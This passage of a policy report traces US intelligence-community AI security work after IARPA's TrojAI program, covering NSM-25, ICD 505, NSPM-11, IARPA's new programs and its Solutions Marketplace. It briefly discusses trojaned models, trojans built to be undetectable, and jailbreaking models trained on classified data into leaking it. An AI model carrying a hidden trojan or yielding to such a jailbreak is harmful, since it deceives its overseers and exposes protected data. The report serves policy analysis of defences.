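It is at least as plausible that the strategy and TrojAI both drew on the same research. The strategy cites work from 2016 to 2018 on how to deceive neural networks, which IARPA's program managers would also have known. The attack it describes most clearly is a very small change to an image, which GARD addresses more than TrojAI does. The strategy probably made AI security research easier to justify inside ODNI, but there is no good evidence that it caused TrojAI.

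### The 2024 memorandum and the directive that followed

In October 2024, shortly before TrojAI's teams finished, President Biden signed NSM-25, which directed eight departments and agencies, including ODNI and the NSA, to prioritise research on AI safety, security, robustness and reliability. IARPA would have been an obvious place for ODNI to do this research, but ODNI could decide where to do it. ODNI also had 180 days to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt or compromise. A planted trojan is one such compromise, although the memorandum required ODNI to assess the threat, not to build a detector.

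Other agencies were responsible for classified testing. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether AI models could assist offensive cyber operations, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks.

ODNI turned the policy into rules for the intelligence agencies on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. Its *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts a chief AI officer in charge of the community's strategic direction on AI and requires each agency to appoint its own. Agencies must record their models in a central registry, audit them, and keep testing for unexpected changes in performance. Staff may attack their own agency's AI only for an authorised purpose, such as testing, and with the approval of the agency's chief AI officer.

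One rule, which concerns the same danger as SAILS and part of BENGAL, requires each agency to decide whether a model could "reveal or recreate" classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, the default is to classify everything the model produces at the highest level of any of that data. This is safe, but it could make a harmless summary too secret for the people who need it. Reliable ways to measure or prevent leakage would let agencies relax the rule. ODNI assigned the chief AI officer to develop guidelines for the agencies' decisions and did not mention IARPA.

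### Which rules apply now

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The administration complained that the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was already drafting a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI.

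This leaves the status of ODNI's 2025 directive unclear. NSPM-11 does not mention it by name. The chief AI officers and their council also rest on other legal authority, so the end of NSM-25 does not clearly end their roles. But the directive's minimum rules for managing risk come directly from NSM-25 and its companion framework, and NSPM-11 orders agencies to align their policies with the new memorandum. The 2019 strategy was an investment plan, not a set of binding rules, and neither memorandum refers to it.

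Acts of Congress are more durable because a president cannot rescind them by memorandum. One law requires the Director of National Intelligence to set minimum standards for evaluating AI models, including tests for attacks and other weaknesses, and to review the standards every year, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*. The intelligence division of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) added more duties in December 2025. The NSA must issue guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by other countries, according to Carahsoft's *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, and the head of each intelligence agency must track and evaluate how its AI performs.

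The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* comes closer to TrojAI's subject. The House and Senate committees want agencies to evaluate the training data and model weights of AI systems they are considering adopting. This is an opinion, not an order, and it concerns whether a system is fit and reliable in general. An agency that followed it would need a method of examining weights, and TrojAI found none that dependably detects trojans in large models.

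NSPM-11 keeps assurance as one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability, but uses the word more broadly than researchers usually do. It requires that no company or adversary be able to switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that a mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Contract clauses may restrain a supplier, but they cannot reveal a change that an adversary made in secret, so meeting this requirement still depends on technical means of detecting tampering.

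The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War (the new title of the Secretary of Defense) and the NSA had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to write a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance and submit standard methods for testing AI. White House officials review both before any publication, and some of the testing methods may be classified. NIST, DARPA and IARPA have no named role in either task. NSPM-11 also orders agencies to prioritise research that makes AI more reliable, robust and controllable. ODNI could do this through IARPA, but the memorandum does not require it to and provides no money for the research.

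## What has happened to the AI security work since 2025?

In spring 2025 IARPA was planning another AI security program, but it has not publicly launched one. That August, the Director of National Intelligence told IARPA to prioritize near-term problems over long-term concepts, and all five of its new AI programs in 2026 are capability programs. An online marketplace where companies and researchers pitch their work to intelligence agencies in five-minute videos now includes AI security.

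### The program Rick Muller planned

Rick Muller, then IARPA's director, said at an Intelligence and National Security Alliance event that LLMs would be a major focus of the next AI security program (Edwards, 2025, *Rick Muller*). He wanted to know how skewed training might have unintended consequences and what kinds of hallucination occur. He also wanted models that could learn from classified data and "not spew out that data if you ask them nicely". A model trained on classified data could be very useful to analysts, but a user who found the right wording might get information they were not cleared to see. Muller said that the right wording is sometimes enough to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to break its own rules.

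The plan seems to have been at an early stage. GovCIO Media & Research's *IARPA Director* quotes Muller asking an audience what the next program should look like. In July 2025 he left for the quantum computing company IonQ, according to Intelligence Community News' *IonQ adds Rick Muller as quantum systems VP*.

There is no public sign that the program started. After Muller's remarks, IARPA's news page carried a call for research on radio waveforms and notices about the five capability programs, but nothing on AI security. In June 2026, its *R&D Opportunities* page listed only those five programs as open to proposals. A classified program would not appear on either page.

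Muller may partly have been describing BENGAL. Hansen reported that when Muller discussed that program in 2024, he also asked how bias enters AI models and how much they hallucinate. But BENGAL can't be a program that was still taking shape in 2025, because IARPA had already chosen its teams. He may have had a larger successor in mind, since a small program like BENGAL is partly a trial for a full one. BENGAL's two years of work began only in 2026, so its final results may not be available until 2028.

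TrojAI's staff expected other programs at DARPA and IARPA to continue their work. Their final report says "it feels that TrojAI is ending too soon", in a passage about threats they had not imagined at the start, such as models that write vulnerable code. DARPA has since started SABER and, with partners, AI Forge. At IARPA, BENGAL is the only public program that might continue this work, but its topics do not include finding trojans in a model's weights. No public IARPA program is working on two of the problems that TrojAI left open: how to detect trojans built with cryptography to be undetectable, and how to guarantee that a repair has removed a trojan.

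### ODNI 2.0 and the near-term order

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, launched a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0 in August 2025. She planned to shrink ODNI by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, she directed IARPA to invest in "actionable solutions" to near-term gaps instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant to IC mission demands".

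That phrase is the only reason ODNI gives for the change at IARPA. The wider argument for the reorganisation is that ODNI had become bloated and taken on tasks outside its mandate. ODNI estimates the savings from cutting back several other units, including $10 million a year from its cyber threat centre, but gives no figure for IARPA and names no IARPA program that wasted money.

BENGAL's history partly supports the government's position. IARPA stopped taking proposals for the program in February 2024, almost two years before the start date it now gives. That is a long wait in a field where the models change every few months. TrojAI had a similar problem, because by its end the leading models were far larger than any it had tested. Faster programs could therefore help AI security as well as intelligence analysis.

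No named critic of the order to IARPA has been found, but the order conflicts with Steven Nixon's reason for creating the agency, which was to protect research from daily demands. IARPA's *Dr. Rick Muller* (2024) still described the director's job as running "high-risk, high-payoff" research.

TrojAI is a good example of what long-term research can offer. Doubleday points out in *IARPA looks to next round of AI cybersecurity research* that the program began before the advances that brought LLMs into wide use. When LLMs became important, it already had a testing system and two main approaches to detection. These didn't transfer easily to the new models, but a program that waited for analysts to report a problem would have had to start from nothing.

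The order does not rule out AI security work. An agency that gives its analysts an LLM needs to know now whether someone has tampered with the model. But a dependable answer may take years of research, so an official could use the order to justify either funding the work or dropping it.

### Who runs IARPA now

IARPA is now part of ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, which Ricky Gill heads. In July, IARPA (2026) said the office had spent the past year trying to give the intelligence agencies better access to private-sector innovation.

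Russell Miller became IARPA's director in December 2025. Jack Cooper, who had been acting deputy and once managed three IARPA programs on detecting human activity, became deputy director in August 2026. The priorities listed on IARPA's leadership page are advanced sensing and processing, microelectronics, commercial space, open-source intelligence and "applied SI", which is probably a misprint for "applied AI". The list doesn't mention AI security, though it ends with "other priorities".

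Gabbard resigned effective June 30, 2026, and President Trump said her deputy, Aaron Lukas, would become acting director, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence* (2026). Her departure does not seem to have changed IARPA's direction. Lukas had been promoting its new programs since January, and the marketplace opened a month after she left.

### The Emerging Technology Accelerator

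The Emerging Technology Accelerator is IARPA's format for short programs that adapt new technology to a particular intelligence need. IARPA's *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (2025) describes them as "lean, agile programs" with "rigorous assessment of relevant performance". More than 550 people registered for the Proposers' Day on January 7, according to IARPA (2026). On April 29, IARPA (2026) released the first five programs, which Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes:

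- ARCADE is an assistant for engineers who design electrical circuits. It reads technical documents and suggests suitable components.
- COSMIC combines commercial satellite data with public information about locations to build models of how places change. An AI system then uses them to answer intelligence questions.
- DECIPHER detects slang, jargon and coded language, works out definitions from context and tracks how the meanings change.
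- LocUS uses sounds and images in a video to work out where someone filmed it, even when the file contains no location data.
- MOVES analyses video of a person to help assess neurological conditions from a distance. It has possible uses in both healthcare and intelligence.

None of these programs aims to secure AI, but COSMIC will depend on the kind of AI that TrojAI never tested. According to IARPA's *COSMIC*, the program's models of places are meant for commercial "agentic" systems, which can plan and carry out a series of steps.

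ARCADE's draft plan keeps IARPA's older method of research with hidden tests, but it schedules only one year of work, whereas TrojAI ran for several years. IARPA's *ARCADE* (2025) sets out two six-month phases, with each team meeting the government every two weeks. In each phase, the teams hand over their source code, and an independent group tests the software on data the teams have not seen. Proposals that merely combine existing software are out of scope.

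Some of the tests measure accuracy, such as the share of key facts that the software extracts correctly from a datasheet. Others ask whether an engineer has good reason to rely on the assistant, which is a form of AI assurance. The testers would measure how many recommendations come with a clear rationale and traceable sources, and how many have a decision trail that the user can audit. They would also measure how quickly the assistant adjusts to a user's feedback:

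adaptability = 1 − (average number of attempts needed ÷ maximum number allowed)

An assistant that needs two attempts on average, with ten allowed, would score 0.8.

One of the draft measures seems to contain a mistake. To combine speed with quality, it multiplies the average time needed to add a document by (1 − defect rate), where the defect rate is the share of required fields that the software gets wrong. A system that takes ten seconds per document would score 10 if it made no errors and 5 if it got half the fields wrong. If a shorter time is better, the measure rewards errors. Dividing by (1 − defect rate) would penalise them. IARPA calls the metrics preliminary, so it may have corrected this since.

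None of ARCADE's draft metrics covers deliberate attack, so a system could meet every target without being checked for altered data or trojans. For example, an adversary might alter a datasheet so that the assistant recommends a faulty component. IARPA also wants teams to be able to replace the underlying language model when a newer one comes out, and any trojan in the new model would come with it.

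IARPA contracts for these programs through prototype "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many of the usual federal procurement rules. They are meant to speed up awards and attract companies that do not normally work for the government. According to Smith, a project must meet at least one of three conditions:

- A non-profit research institution or a "non-traditional" defence contractor, roughly a company outside the established defence industry, plays a significant part.
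- All the significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or non-traditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.

IARPA does not appear to have announced any awards under the five programs.

### AI security in the Solutions Marketplace

The IARPA Solutions Marketplace opened on August 1, 2026, and will take submissions until July 31, 2027. The Applied Research Institute manages it for IARPA. One of its five subject areas is "Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Security", which IARPA (2026) divides into six parts:

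| Part | Examples of what IARPA wants | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Model integrity | Detecting poisoned data, resisting inputs designed to fool a model, protecting weights from theft or copying | AI security |
| Autonomous cyber operations | Stopping malware that keeps changing form, detecting AI-generated phishing, defending networks with AI agents | Cyber defence |
| Supply chain and infrastructure | Tamper-proof records of training, physical protection of computing clusters, training that keeps sensitive data private | AI security |
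| Governance | Guardrails, human oversight, provable limits on what an AI system can do | AI assurance and control |
| Software flaws found by AI | Writing patches automatically and proving mathematically that they work | Cyber defence |
| Evaluation | Benchmarks and red teams for new security products | All of these |

The area covers much more than TrojAI did. It includes model theft, as well as the detection of poisoned training data, which TrojAI mostly did not address. IARPA does not specifically ask for ways to find trojans in finished models, but the list is open-ended and a trojan detector would fit under model integrity.

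A company, university or individual begins by submitting a form, five slides and a video of up to five minutes. The video must define the problem, explain the technical approach, describe the benefit to intelligence work and set out a pricing model. All of the material must be unclassified and free of proprietary information. Marketplace staff first check that the submission follows the rules, including that the video is audible and its charts are legible.

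At least three experts, one each from government, industry and academia, then assess it. Technical merit counts for 45 percent, mission impact for 30, the definition of the problem for 15 and the pricing model for 10. A government official makes the final decision and rates the submission "awardable" or "non-awardable", normally within 30 days of the end of the month in which it arrived. Unsuccessful applicants get comments and can try again as often as they like.

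An awardable submission stays in the marketplace for 24 months, during which an intelligence agency can negotiate a contract for it without holding another competition. Several agencies can use the same submission, but an awardable rating does not guarantee a contract. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) notes that the Air Force's Platform One already uses the same "ready to award" approach.

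### Judging a video and running a test

The assessors judge a description of a product and do not have to run it. In TrojAI, by contrast, NIST ran every detector on models that the teams had never seen. If a company pitched a trojan detector with a perfect score on its own tests, the panel could reasonably find the approach innovative, feasible and achievable, the three elements of technical merit. But the process would not reveal whether the detector fails on less obvious trojans, as at least one of TrojAI's top LLM detectors did. The ban on proprietary information also limits how closely the panel can examine the method.

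This makes "vetted technologies", IARPA's term for the marketplace's contents, rather generous. IARPA also says agencies will be able to browse solutions already developed and in use, but the rules allow submissions at every stage of readiness, down to paper studies of basic principles, and readiness does not affect the rating.

The marketplace still has advantages. A panel can give an answer in weeks, whereas TrojAI's testers had to train thousands of models. Where good products already exist, as they may for some kinds of network defence, a quick route to a contract is probably more useful to an agency than another research program. The marketplace can also lead to research contracts. An agency can test products before it buys, but it would have to arrange the tests itself, and the rules don't require rival products to be given the same hidden test.

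According to IARPA's marketplace page, government users were to get access to the first accepted submissions in September 2026. On September 24, Jaxon, a Boston company, announced that its product DSAIL had received an awardable rating. It appears to be the only company to have announced one. DSAIL uses formal logic to check an AI system's output against a set of written rules before anyone acts on it. This is closer to AI assurance than to AI security, because its main purpose is to catch errors and hallucinations. Such a check can prove that an answer follows the rules, but not that the rules cover everything that might go wrong. Jaxon's announcement gives no error rates or test results and mentions no contract.
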